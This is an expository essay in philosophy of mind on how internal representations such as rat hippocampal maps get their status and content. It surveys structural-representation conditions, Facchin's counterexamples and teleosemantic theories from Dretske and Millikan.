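# Hybrid and Task-Oriented Accounts of What Internal Representations Are About

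## Two questions about internal representations

An internal representation is a state or structure inside a cognitive system that stands in for something else, usually in the system's surroundings, and helps the system deal with it. Psychologists and neuroscientists posit them to explain how people and other animals reach for objects, understand sentences and find their way around. A theory of internal representation has to specify which states or structures in a brain are representations and what each one is about. Philosophers of mind disagree about both questions, and much of their recent disagreement concerns animals that seem to have internal maps.

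### A rat with a map

In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that rats learning mazes often behaved as though they knew the layout. He proposed that learning sets up "something like a field map of the environment" in the animal's brain. As *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* points out, the phrase was a little unfortunate, since nothing in a brain looks like a flat sheet with the maze drawn on it. Neuroscientists now use "cognitive map" to mean a pattern of neural activity that corresponds to the surroundings in such a way that operations on the pattern yield conclusions about the world, such as the shortest path between two places.

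The best-known evidence comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. In the early 1970s John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found neurons there, now called place cells, that each fire when a rat is in one particular part of its enclosure. When the rat moves elsewhere, a different set begins to fire. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* recounts O'Keefe's suggestion that an experimenter could fairly easily work out where the animal was from the firing alone. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* reports that the cells can keep firing in the same place after experimenters remove some of the landmarks, so they are not simply reacting to a nearby sight or smell.

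Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, attributes the map-like structure to the connections between position detectors, not to the detectors alone. Cells that correspond to neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and when the rat is resting or about to set off, they fire in sequences that trace routes, including routes to food that the rat then takes. In a simplified picture, several sequences that end at the food run through the rat's brain, and the rat takes the route whose sequence is quickest. David Foster and John Widloski recorded from a rat in a reconfigurable maze and found that the sequences matched its layout and adapted when the layout changed. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* sets out to explain this result.

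The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical thing that does the representing, considered apart from what it represents. In the rat, it is the place cells and the links of activation between them. The *content* is how things are according to the representation, such as that one corner lies next to another. The same vehicle can have different contents. Shea's example is the string of letters "barn", which stands for a farm building in English and means "child" in Swedish.

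A representation's content gives it *accuracy conditions*, the ways the world has to be for the representation to be right. If two place cells represent two corners as neighbours by activating each other, the representation is accurate when the corners are neighbours and inaccurate when they are far apart. An inaccurate representation is a *misrepresentation*, a mismatch between the content and whatever the representation ought to be accurate about. In Shea's example, a rat whose place cells misrepresent its current position sets off in the wrong direction and fails to reach the food. Everyday explanations of failure follow the same pattern. A man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is misses his train, and the size of his mistake explains why he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train left.

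According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022), many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to genuine representation. Error also makes content puzzling. The accuracy of the rat's map depends on where things are in the maze, but the neurons activate one another in the same way whether the map is right or wrong. Accuracy therefore seems to make no difference to processing inside the rat. Yet psychologists cite accuracy and error to explain why the rat eats or goes hungry.

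### Being a map, and being a map of this valley

We can ask two questions about a paper map of a valley. The first is what makes the sheet of paper a map. A decent answer would mention that its marks have the same layout as features on the ground, and that people use this layout to plan their walks. The second is what makes it a map of this valley in particular. A decent answer to this would mention the surveyors who measured this valley and not the next one, or the walking club that prints the sheet for visitors here.

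The answer about layout and route planning applies equally to the map of the next valley. Two sheets can be maps in exactly the same way and be about different places, so what makes them maps cannot explain why they differ in subject. Likewise, explaining what a sheet is about need not explain what makes it a map. The valley's name on a signpost is about this valley because people have long used the word for it. The same explanation would account for the title at the top of the map, and it does not involve layout or route planning.

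Shea uses an example to show how much being a map requires. The pebbles scattered on Horse Guards Parade in London can be paired with the settlements, mountains and rivers of India so that the two arrangements correspond, but nobody would call the pebbles a map. The colonial Survey of India was an achievement because it produced a sheet on which the relevant arrangement was easy for people to see and matched distances that mattered to the regime.

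The *status question* asks what makes a state or mechanism a representation at all, and the *content-determination question* asks what makes a given representation about one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates them in roughly these terms and adds that the debate has tended to focus on content. Cummins (1989) had already drawn this distinction in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, between theories of meaningfulness, which explain why a thing has any meaning, and theories of meaning, which explain why it has the meaning it does. He noted that a theory of meaningfulness plainly need not explain particular meanings, but that it is less obvious that anyone could explain a thing's particular meaning without also explaining why it means anything. He held that each theory of meaning he examined did entail a theory of meaningfulness.

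His point applies to the signpost. The story about local usage that explains what the word means also explains why it means something. It does not explain how a map represents, which is by having a layout that people can use in place of the terrain. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, draws a similar distinction between the functional role of representing and the content that goes with the role. He complains that accounts of representation either conflate the two or ignore the role, and he suggests that some theories philosophers treat as rivals are complementary because they are about different things. Shea chooses not to separate the two questions. Since understanding representational content requires answers to both, he builds his theory so that the same conditions make a state a representation and give it its content.

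Scientists face both questions, though not always together. Psychologists agree that the mirror neuron system, which responds both to an animal's own actions and to the actions of others, represents something, but they disagree about whether it represents other agents' goals or merely their patterns of movement. In research on rats, the question is sometimes whether the animals are using a map at all. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* defends what it calls a radical claim about one navigation task, that the animals get home by path integration, keeping a running tally of their own movements, and need not remember the location of home in any explicit sense. If that is right, an animal can take a new and efficient path to a goal without using a map of where the goal is, so the behaviour alone does not show that a map guided it.

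### Why a brain is harder than a sheet of paper

The paper map is an imperfect guide. *Using and understanding maps* argues that no single notion of representation fits every map or every use of one. The larger difficulty is that both answers about the valley map relied on the people who surveyed the valley, printed the sheet and read it. Lee and Calder (2023) observe in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* that representational artefacts get their content at least partly from the norms by which ordinary agents use them, and that there are no agents inside a brain to fix the meaning of anything. An experimenter can read the rat's position off its place cells, but rats were navigating long before anyone recorded from them.

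Shea explains why at least some mental representations must have content that they do not get from other representations or from an interpreter. The word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think about cats. If those thoughts got their content from further thoughts, those further thoughts would need a source for theirs, and so on without end. An inner interpreter that looked up what each burst of neural firing meant would face the same problem, since it would have to understand what it found.

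Shea's alternative, which he takes from Daniel Dennett, does not require understanding. When a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, other bees fly to the nectar. To do this, they need only a causal disposition to fly to the location that corresponds to the dance, without grasping what the dance means. On the kind of theory Shea uses to illustrate the strategy, this disposition gives the dance its meaning. Applying the same strategy to a brain means looking for content in the interactions between simple components, none of which understands anything.

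Most theorists in this field are naturalists, who want to explain content in terms that are not mental or semantic. They therefore cannot answer either question by appealing to what anyone means or intends by a state of the hippocampus. They can appeal to what causes the state, what it resembles and what behaviour it leads to. Many also appeal to its proper function, the effect for which natural selection favoured its ancestors.

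### What a representation is applied to

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* adds a third question, about what a representation is applied to. In its example, somebody sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a slinking cat. The vehicle is presumably some neural state, which the entry writes as CAT, and its content is *cat*. The perceiver applies this state to the newspaper on this occasion, so the newspaper is what philosophers call the *target*, a term from Cummins's later work. The perceiver misrepresents the newspaper because the content does not fit the target.

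The *target question* is what makes the newspaper the target of CAT on this occasion. Explaining why the neural state is a representation and why its content is *cat* does not answer this question, because both explanations would have been the same if a real cat had gone by. Saying that CAT is about whatever triggers it does not help either, because its content would then have to include windblown newspaper as well as cats, and the perceiver would not have made a mistake.

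Similarly, a walker who picks up the map of the next valley by accident may have one that is accurate in every detail about the ground the surveyors measured. She gets lost because she is using it in the wrong valley. Explaining her mistake requires mentioning both the valley the map describes and the one she is walking through. The older version of the encyclopedia entry acknowledged that teleological theories deal mainly with content determination, and held that a complete account of how mental states can be about things needs answers to all three questions. The revised entry names only two key questions, status and content determination.

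### Hybrid and task-oriented approaches

Lee and Calder distinguish two broad approaches to the content-determination question. They begin from the notion of a structural representation, an internal structure that guides behaviour because relations among its parts mirror relations among things in the world, as in the rat's map. A *hybrid account* uses this notion to determine which mechanisms are representations, and a separate theory to determine what they are about. The separate theory is usually teleosemantics, a family of theories on which content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. A *task-oriented account* bases content on the structure's existing role in guiding action, and distinguishes content from target. Roughly, the target is what the system applies the structure to, and the content is how things would have to be for behaviour guided by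 that structure to succeed. When a rat uses the map of its training maze in a new maze, the target is the new maze, but the content concerns the old one. Lee and Calder do not side with either approach, and they remark that the two may be integrated. Identifying a representation's target may first require knowing what task the system is performing, or what the mechanism's proper function is, and finding this out may require a theory such as teleosemantics.

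## What structural resemblance settles and what it leaves open

Hybrid and task-oriented accounts both start from the notion of a structural representation, such as the rat's map. Some philosophers also hope to derive a theory of content from this notion. Artiga (2024) mentions this hope in *Understanding Structural Representations* but sets the issue aside. Resemblance answers the status question fairly well, though some dispute this, but it answers the content-determination question badly.

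### The job description challenge

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, imagines a kidney specialist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Asked how, the specialist describes nephrons and hormones, which explains the filtering but not why the specialist mentioned representations. William Ramsey made the same complaint about cognitive science in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). His *job description challenge* is the demand that anyone who calls a mechanism a representation show that it does recognisably representational work, as opposed to the work of a filter or a switch. For Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, this means that the mechanism's being a representation has to help explain what the system does.

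Ramsey takes his standards for what counts as a representation from ordinary usage. As Morgan summarizes them, a representation is about something, can misrepresent, and has content that bears on what it causes. Paper maps meet these standards with the help of the people who read them, but a map in the hippocampus would have to meet them without such help.

To show that a mechanism is a representation, we have to explain how it functions as one as well as what its content is. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, separates these two demands and points out that the well-known naturalistic theories of content address only the demand for content. Philosophers usually try to meet the demand for function by analogy. Calling a neural state a representation is informative if the state works in the brain much as a map works for a walker. But if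 it works much as a battery does, we learn nothing by saying that it represents how much longer the device can run, and we may look for a code when we should be asking how the energy is stored.

Ramsey's main example of failure is the *receptor*, a state that reliably correlates with some condition in the world. Neuroscientists describe many neurons this way, such as cells in a frog's eye that fire in response to small, dark, moving things. A single place cell, considered apart from its connections, is another example.

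Mere covariation is much too common to make something a representation. The level of the sea varies with the position of the moon, but the sea does not represent the moon. Fred Dretske tried to say what else is needed. In his later work, a state V *indicates* a condition T when finding V makes T more likely:

P(T | V) > P(T)

Dretske had earlier required V to make T certain. On that rule, a cell that fires at both flies and windblown specks would not indicate flies, only "flies or specks". He also required that the system have acquired V because V indicates T, through learning or natural selection. Other philosophers also allow deliberate design.

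A gun's firing pin meets these requirements. When the pin is touching the cartridge, somebody has probably pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include firing pins because of this connection. Yet nobody thinks that a gun contains a representation of its trigger. The pin just passes on the effect of the pull. Ramsey's own example is a gardener who plants a tree to shade a particular spot at a particular time of day. She uses the way the shadow depends on the sun, but she does so to keep cool. If she had used the same shadow to tell the time, it would have been serving as a representation. Facchin adds that if receptors count as representations, so do firing pins and thermostats, and the term no longer picks out anything of special interest to psychology.

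Morgan thinks Ramsey concludes too much from such cases. The cases show that a state does not become a representation just because a system has recruited it as an indicator, but the state might still be a representation for some further reason. For example, fruit flies have temperature-sensitive neurons that keep them away from extreme heat. The fly uses these neurons to stay cool, but it could also get information from them about where the heat is. Morgan seems right, but anyone who calls the neurons representations still has to give that further reason. Structural representation is the most popular attempt to supply one.

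### The four conditions

Most of the recent literature uses the version from Paweł Gładziejewski, who took four features of ordinary maps and made them conditions on internal representations: structural correspondence, action guidance, decouplability and system-detectable error. Lee and Calder adopt the same four.

*Structural correspondence* is a match between two sets of relations. To state it exactly, let V be a set of vehicles with a relation R among them, and let W be a set of things in the world with a relation S among them. Let f be a function that assigns to each vehicle something in W. Then f is a *homomorphism* if, for all vehicles a and b,

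if R(a, b), then S(f(a), f(b)).

If there are several relations on the vehicles, each needs a corresponding relation in the world that meets this requirement. An *isomorphism* is stricter because it pairs the vehicles and the things one to one, with nothing left over, and replaces "if" with "if and only if".

In the rat, V is a set of place cells, R is the relation of strongly activating one another, f takes each cell to the place where it normally fires, and S is the relation of being close together. The function f is a homomorphism if it always takes cells that strongly activate one another to places that are close together. It is unlikely to be an isomorphism, because several cells can share a place. Morgan thinks homomorphism captures the idea better because it allows the two sides to differ in number. The definition is still too strict, because a single wrong link would break the homomorphism,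 and a map with one mistake is still a map. Lee and Calder therefore ask for only as much correspondence as the task requires.

Theorists also disagree about what the matching relations must do. In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, Heemskerk and Piccinini contrast the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who requires only that the relations match, with Shea, who requires that the relation among the vehicles itself represent the relation in the world.

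*Action guidance* requires the correspondence to affect what the system does. We can test for this by imagining the relations among the vehicles scrambled and everything else unchanged. The rat's map meets the requirement. If the rat takes the route whose sequence of cells reaches the food quickest, then rewiring the cells so that those for distant places activate one another would send it the wrong way.

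A thermostat does not seem to represent temperature by structural resemblance. Its metal strip gets longer as the room gets warmer, so the order of the lengths matches the order of the temperatures, but Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argue that this match plays no part in making the thermostat work. A strip that was longest at a middling temperature would work just as well, provided that each length still occurred at its own temperature and triggered the right response.

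*Decouplability* means that the system can use the representation without being in contact with what it represents, as a tourist can plan a trip with a map of a city she has never visited. Gładziejewski distinguishes weak from strong decoupling. A mechanism is weakly decoupled from a thing when the thing is acting on at most one of the mechanism and the part of the system that uses it. It is strongly decoupled when the thing is not in causal contact with the system. The rat's map is also decouplable, because the sequences run through routes to food while the rat is resting somewhere else.

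Ramsey himself does not insist on this condition. One of his examples of a structural representation is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which takes the car round an S-shaped road. The groove steers the car only while the car is moving.

*System-detectable error* requires that the system can register when the representation is wrong. Rats appear to meet this condition, since the sequences David Foster and John Widloski recorded adapted when the maze's layout changed. Lee and Calder note that detecting an error and correcting it are different abilities in principle, but they treat them as one condition because it is hard to see how anyone could observe the detection without the correction.

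Error detection has the weakest support of the four conditions. Facchin objects that Gładziejewski gives no real justification for requiring it, except that it rules out awkward counterexamples. He also notes Gładziejewski's concession that a system that fails at something often cannot tell whether its representation was inaccurate or whether it misapplied an accurate one. This is a problem for the condition. The walker who took the map of the next valley knows that she is lost, but she would be wrong to conclude that the map is mistaken. Likewise, a rat that finds no food has detected a failure, but not necessarily a misrepresentation.

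### Receptors that meet all four conditions

Facchin argues that the four conditions do not answer Ramsey's challenge. His premises are that receptors are not representations and that some receptors meet all four conditions. If both are true, meeting the conditions is not enough to make something a representation. He takes the first premise from Ramsey and others, and defends the second by going through the conditions in turn.

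Structural correspondence is easy to achieve. The thermostat's strip has it, since the strip is longer at higher temperatures. Other receptors have it too, because their states correlate with states of the world, and the states on each side are related to one another in some way.

Action guidance is harder to establish, because the thermostat seemed to fail the scrambling test. Facchin replies that the thermostat still needs one match, a match in time. Suppose the room goes from cool to mild to warm, but the strip takes on its cool length, then its warm length, then its mild length. When the room is mild, the strip has its warm length, so the thermostat does the wrong thing. The thermostat therefore works only when the sequence of lengths matches the sequence of temperatures. Facchin concludes that every system that relies on a receptor exploits at least this correspondence.

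It is doubtful that the thermostat exploits the structural match. A thermostat can respond only to the current length of its strip, not to the order in which the lengths occur. In Facchin's case, it goes wrong because one length occurs at the wrong temperature, and we can explain that without mentioning the order. In the rat, by contrast, the order in which the cells fire helps to select the route. Facchin anticipates a similar objection, which he finds in Shea, that a receptor succeeds because it indicates something and the structural match is irrelevant. He replies that indication is a kind of structural match. This may be true, but it shows only that the match is present whenever the receptor is working, while the condition requires the system to be sensitive to the match.

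Facchin's example of decouplability is the DidaBot, a simple robot that uses proximity sensors on its sides to gather cubes into clusters. It cannot sense what is in front of it. If it happens to run into a cube, it pushes the cube until a side sensor detects another one, then turns away and leaves the first cube behind. The sensors thus control the pushing while no cube is affecting them, which gives weak decoupling.

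As an example of strong decoupling, he cites a robot that Harvey and colleagues produced by artificial evolution to follow a moving target. When the target is out of sight, one unit in the robot's network, originally a touch sensor, feeds its noisy output back into itself until the robot starts to spin round and look for it, so the behaviour begins inside a receptor without input from the target.

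For error detection, Facchin uses a robot whose control system Bovet designed. Each of the robot's senses has a small network with three groups of units. One group registers what the sense is receiving, another registers what it should be receiving given the activity of the rest of the robot, and the third registers the difference and passes it on. The motors run only when there is a difference. In experiments by Bovet and Pfeifer, this robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. It started each trial in a different arm from the reward, with no causal contact with it. Facchin concludes that the robot's receptors meet all four conditions together.

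This conclusion is open to question because one mechanism is supposed to meet the conditions in relation to one thing. Bovet's receptors correspond to what the robot is currently sensing, but the robot is decoupled from the reward.

Facchin imagines a device that avoids this problem. An optical smoke detector sounds an alarm when smoke deflects a beam of light onto a sensitive surface, which closes a switch. Suppose that fires in the building also produce a heavy toxic smoke that stays near the floor and lingers after the fire is out. The detector is on the ceiling and cannot sense this smoke, so an engineer puts a capacitor, which stores electrical energy, between the switch and the alarm. A longer fire produces more heavy smoke and stores more energy in the capacitor, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the smoke lingers. The capacitor's states match the amounts of heavy smoke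 over time and control the alarm, although the device has no contact with that smoke. If the engineer adds a timer that shuts off the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms that there was a fire, the system can also detect its own false alarms.

On Facchin's reading, the capacitor now meets all four conditions but is still just a battery that keeps the alarm ringing. Adding the timer did not change how the capacitor works, so he sees no reason to think it made the capacitor a representation. Readers who reject his argument about order in time can also object here, because the capacitor meets the action guidance condition only if that argument holds.

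A defender might answer that structural representations pass Ramsey's test because their accuracy causes success. The more accurate the rat's map, the more reliably the rat gets fed. Facchin replies that the same is true of the firing pin. The less its position corresponds to the trigger's, the more the gun fires at random, but this persuades no one that guns contain representations.

### Replies to Facchin

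Lee and Calder accept Facchin's examples for the sake of argument. A defender could respond by adding a fifth condition, but Lee and Calder know of no candidate and think refining the existing conditions is a clearer way forward. The correspondence between a strip and a temperature is thin compared with what an animal would need to compare routes it has not yet taken, and a defender could give a more detailed account of what the richer correspondence involves. Nobody has yet done this fully. The contrast between the thermostat and the rat suggests examining whether relations among the vehicles affect behaviour beyond what each vehicle does by itself.

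Another reply, defended by Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) in *Structural and indicator representations*, is that the difference is one of degree. Lee and Calder report that Rutar and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Correspondence becomes richer as a structure has more finely divided states and more relations that the system can use. Decoupling increases as the structure depends more on activity inside the brain and less on stimulation from outside. The thermostat's strip and the rat's map then lie at different points on one scale. A drawback is that there will sometimes be no definite answer to whether something is a representation, but many useful concepts also have unclear cases.

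Morgan goes further and accepts the receptors as representations. He compares Gallistel's theory with Dretske's. For Gallistel, one system represents another when the two are homomorphic, causal connections maintain the homomorphism, and the homomorphism helps to guide behaviour towards the represented system. For Dretske, a state represents a condition when it depends on that condition and has been recruited to guide behaviour towards it. The only apparent difference is the homomorphism, and Morgan argues that anything that reliably covaries with something else is homomorphic to it. A car's oil light and fuel gauge are both measuring instruments, although the light has only two states and the gauge has many. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, likewise puts structural representations in the same class as liquid thermometers.

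On Morgan's view, the internal clocks by which plants keep time with day and night count as structural representations. The clock of a Somalian cavefish does not, because the fish evolved in darkness for millions of years and its clock now runs on a 47-hour cycle that tracks nothing in its environment. Morgan concludes that there is nothing distinctively mental about structural representation, and that explaining memory and imagination will require a richer notion of representation.

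Lee and Calder say that Marc Artiga also accepts that some receptors pass Ramsey's test, but they are more cautious than Morgan about how many do. They point out that a single neuron that fires at a stimulus does not meet all four conditions, and that Facchin had to add a good deal to the standard examples to find receptors that did.

Facchin's argument should therefore persuade only those who are more confident that the capacitor is not a representation than that the four conditions are right. One could also object that if even the rat's map fails Ramsey's challenge, the challenge is too hard. Facchin answers that other kinds of representation may still meet it, such as the internal symbols that stand for numbers when a system calculates. Ramsey himself allowed that two uses of the notion of representation in classical cognitive science meet the challenge, as Hutto (2011) reports in *Representation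 reconsidered*.

### Why correspondence cannot fix content

Even if the rat's map qualifies as a representation, the correspondence that helped to make it one cannot explain which place the map is about, as a small example shows.

Four neurons that fire at different strengths can be paired with four people of different heights, the weakest-firing neuron with the shortest person, the next weakest with the next shortest, and so on. One neuron then fires more weakly than another exactly when its person is shorter, so the pairing is an isomorphism. The neurons correspond equally well to the same people ordered by age, though the pairing may be different, and to four cities ordered by population or four stars ordered by brightness. The same is true of any four things that differ along some dimension, and the firing gives no reason to choose one set over another.

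These examples use relations that we already have words for, but the mathematical definition does not require that. As *Is Structure Not Enough* sets it out, the definition of a two-place relation on a set is just a set of ordered pairs of its members, and the pairs need have nothing in common. Take a spoon, a shoe, the Moon and Lake Geneva. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair them with the neurons. Choose any of these, for instance v1 with the Moon, v2 with the shoe, v3 with the spoon and v4 with the lake. Then let S be the relation that consists of these six pairs:

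(Moon, shoe), (Moon, spoon), (Moon, lake), (shoe, spoon), (shoe, lake), (spoon, lake)

One neuron fires more weakly than another exactly when their objects stand in the relation S, because we chose the pairs to make this true, so the pairing is an isomorphism. The same method works for the other 23 pairings, with a different S each time, and for any other four objects. So if there is no limit on the relations, the world only has to contain four things to match the neurons' structure. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar difficulty in 1928 for Bertrand Russell's account of scientific knowledge as knowledge of structure. Morgan makes a related point about representation, that almost anything might be homomorphic with almost anything else once we ignore enough detail.

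Ruling out artificial relations like S and allowing only natural ones, such as distance, reduces the number of candidates but still leaves too many. Suppose that four place cells activate one another in a ring, c1 with c2, c2 with c3, c3 with c4 and c4 with c1, and that the rat lives in a square box. The relation in the world is being neighbouring corners. We can pair c1 with any of the four corners and c2 with either of that corner's neighbours, and this fixes the corners for the other two cells. So even with the right box and relation fixed, 4 × 2 = 8 pairings preserve the structure. An identical box next door provides eight more. A larger and less regular maze would remove the symmetries within the maze, but a duplicate of that maze would still provide another pairing that preserves the structure.

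Resemblance also occurs without representation. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that everything resembles itself, and that if one thing resembles another, the second also resembles the first. But a map does not represent itself, and a valley does not represent its map. Morgan suggests that a map of the New York subway might match the connections among some neurons in its reader's brain, although it is not a map of those neurons.

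Ramsey answers that the thing scientists want to explain determines what the structure is a model of. If psychologists posit a map to explain how a rat finds its way home, it is a map of the rat's surroundings, not of some stars in Andromeda. Morgan finds this puzzling and objects that it makes the content depend on observers. Rats' maps would then have had no definite content until somebody began to study rats, which naturalists in particular cannot accept.

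Ramsey also hints that causes might determine which corner each cell represents. If each cell represents whichever corner makes it fire, only one of the eight pairings survives, and the box next door is ruled out. But if c1 occasionally fires in the wrong corner, a rule that counts every cause could not treat that firing as a mistake, as with CAT and the windblown newspaper. We would need some way to separate the causes that determine what a cell represents from those that do not.

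### Correspondences that the system uses

The condition of action guidance is a better way to rule out irrelevant correspondences, because it admits only those that the system uses. Neurons can be ordered by how strongly they fire, but also by size or distance from the skull, and each ordering corresponds to countless things. We can ignore any ordering that has no effect on behaviour. We can also ignore most of the things that the remaining orderings correspond to. If the links among the rat's place cells stopped matching the layout of the maze, the rat would fail to find food, but it makes no difference to the rat whether they match the stars in Andromeda.

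Facchin therefore holds that this condition solves the problem of indeterminacy. A vehicle represents one thing, rather than the many others it resembles, because it guides the system's actions about that thing. This condition excludes the stars and the duplicate box, and it explains why the map is not a map of itself. But it relies on the idea that an action is about one thing and not another, which is close to what we were trying to explain.

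Suppose our four neurons now guide a rat's choice between the four corners of its box. Each corner has its own neuron, and the rat goes to the corner whose neuron fires most strongly. The corners contain different amounts of food, and a lamp hangs over the fullest feeder, so the corners with more food are also warmer. The firing strengths then correspond to both the amounts of food and the temperatures, through the same pairing of neurons with corners. Scrambling the firing strengths would disrupt both correspondences.

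One day somebody moves the lamp, and the rat goes to a corner that is warm but has no food. The neurons have misrepresented that corner if they represent amounts of food, but have represented it accurately if they represent warmth. We cannot tell which they represent by examining the match more closely or by tracing how the neurons produce the movement, since they matched both food and warmth before the lamp was moved, and the movement is the same on either view.

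We could settle the question if we knew what the rat's choice was supposed to achieve. If it was supposed to get the rat fed, it failed because the firing strengths no longer matched the amounts of food. Dretske similarly held that an indicator has a determinate content only if it produces movements whose success depends on what it indicates. Shea counts a correspondence as exploited only if it matters to the system's functions.

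All of these proposals need a standard of success. The trip to the corner also warmed the rat, used up energy and left footprints in the sawdust, and a different standard could count any of these effects as success. The four conditions do not supply the standard. In a later paper, *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin reads them as answering only the status question, and observes that Gualtiero Piccinini and Wanja Wiese have both tried to add an independent theory of content. To treat getting fed as success and the footprints as a side effect, we have to appeal to the rat's task or to the function of the mechanism that sent it to the corner.

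## Proper function and teleosemantics

Teleosemantics uses a mechanism's history to supply the standard of success that the four conditions lack. Suppose a mechanism sends rats to corners, and rats have it because mechanisms of that type got earlier rats fed. Then the mechanism's function is to get the rat fed. Leaving footprints is only a side effect, because it played no part in why rats came to have the mechanism.

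### Functions and malfunctions

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. Animals whose hearts pumped well tended to have more offspring, which inherited genes for similar hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's *proper function*. More generally, a trait's proper function is what earlier traits of its type did that helped their owners reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for the trait. This is close to Karen Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers are not for flying even though its distant ancestors flew.

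The term "proper function" comes from Ruth Millikan, whose *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) stresses that a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, because the animal has a heart only thanks to earlier hearts that pumped. A thing's function also doesn't have to be what it usually does. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few ever do.

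Other definitions of function have trouble with the diseased heart. Robert Cummins defined a part's function as what it contributes to the capacities of a larger system. On this definition, a heart that cannot pump no longer has the function of pumping, so it cannot be failing at it. The definition also gives clouds the function of producing rain in the water cycle, although, as Millikan observes, clouds have no purpose. Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry expresses doubt that a broken heart could meet the second condition. It also gives the counterexample of a man who grips a live electric pole and cannot let go because of the current. His grip is there because it lets the current through, but letting the current through is not its function.

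A proper function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. The standard is only descriptive, so failing to meet it implies nothing about what anyone ought to do, just as being below average height doesn't. Most teleosemanticists accept functions that come from learning as well as from natural selection, and Millikan also allows a new device to derive a function from the mechanism that produced it.

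Teleosemantic theories explain misrepresentation in terms of failure to perform a function. They disagree about whose function matters and what that function is.

### Dretske: the function to indicate

For Dretske, a representation is about whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can have this function even when it fails to perform it, so representations can be wrong.

The philosopher Stephen Stich outlines how a state could get such a function through conditioning. Suppose a state in an animal indicates food but does not yet affect how the animal moves. Training then makes the state cause a movement because it indicates food. From then on, indicating food is the state's function, so if the state occurs when there is no food, it misrepresents.

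Most discussions of teleosemantics use the frog as a test case. Cells in the frog's visual system fire when something small, dark and moving goes by, and the frog darts out its tongue. In the wild it usually catches an insect, but it will also snap at a pellet. If the signal is about food, it misrepresents the pellet, but if it is about small, dark, moving things, it is accurate even though the frog gets no food.

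Dretske's idea does not determine which. If indicating a condition only requires making it more likely, the frog's signal indicates both, and both help to explain why frogs have it. Martínez shows why in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* by comparing the benefits. He uses a simplified theory based on Dretske's and an imaginary creature that grabs orange, round things, most of which are peaches, but his argument applies equally well to the frog.

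Suppose that an ancestral frog's signal fired at 100 small, dark, moving things, 90 of them insects and 10 of them debris. An insect was worth 10 units of fitness, and a wasted snap cost 1. If we treat the signal as an indicator of food, it had 90 hits and 10 false alarms, which comes to

90 × 10 − 10 × 1 = 890.

If we treat it as an indicator of small, dark, moving things, it had 100 hits and no false alarms. The average hit was worth 8.9 units, because some of the hits were debris, so the total is

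100 × 8.9 = 890.

Both descriptions are of the same 100 snaps, so the benefit to the frog is the same under each, and we cannot use that benefit to choose between them.

Dretske recognised a similar difficulty in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but the representation is correct if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

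In 1986, Dretske proposed restricting determinate content to creatures that can keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearby signs would be what the state has the function to indicate. This restriction seems to exclude innate perceptual systems, including the frog's, and he appears to have later dropped it as a general requirement. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

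### Millikan: what the consumer needs

Millikan's theory gives more weight to how a system uses a representation. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the *producer* of the signal, and those that dive are its *consumers*. Within a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer a system that controls movement. For Millikan, natural selection or learning must have shaped the producer and consumer to work together.

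We can work out what the signal is about from its consumers. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau applies the idea to vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. Each call is true in the circumstance where the response to it helps the monkeys survive, so the calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively.

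Millikan generalizes this. A consumer performs its function in the *Normal* way (she uses a capital N) when it performs it the way its ancestors did on the occasions that explain why consumers of its type still exist. On those occasions, the signals matched conditions in the world according to some rule. For the beavers, the rule pairs a splash at a certain place and time with danger at that place and time. For honeybees, it pairs the length and direction of part of the dance with the distance and direction of nectar. A representation's content is the condition that the rule pairs with it.

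Such a rule is a kind of structural correspondence, since changes in the signal go with changes in what it is about. But it relates a range of possible signals to a range of conditions. Unlike a map of a valley, a single splash does not need parts arranged like the parts of the danger it signals.

In the frog's case, the consumer is the system that aims and fires the tongue. Its function is to provide food, because natural selection preserved it for doing so. For the system to provide food on past occasions, the signal had to correspond to food within reach. Darkness, movement and the light that an insect reflects into the frog's eye do not nourish the frog. The signal is therefore about food at that place and time, and it misrepresents the pellet as food.

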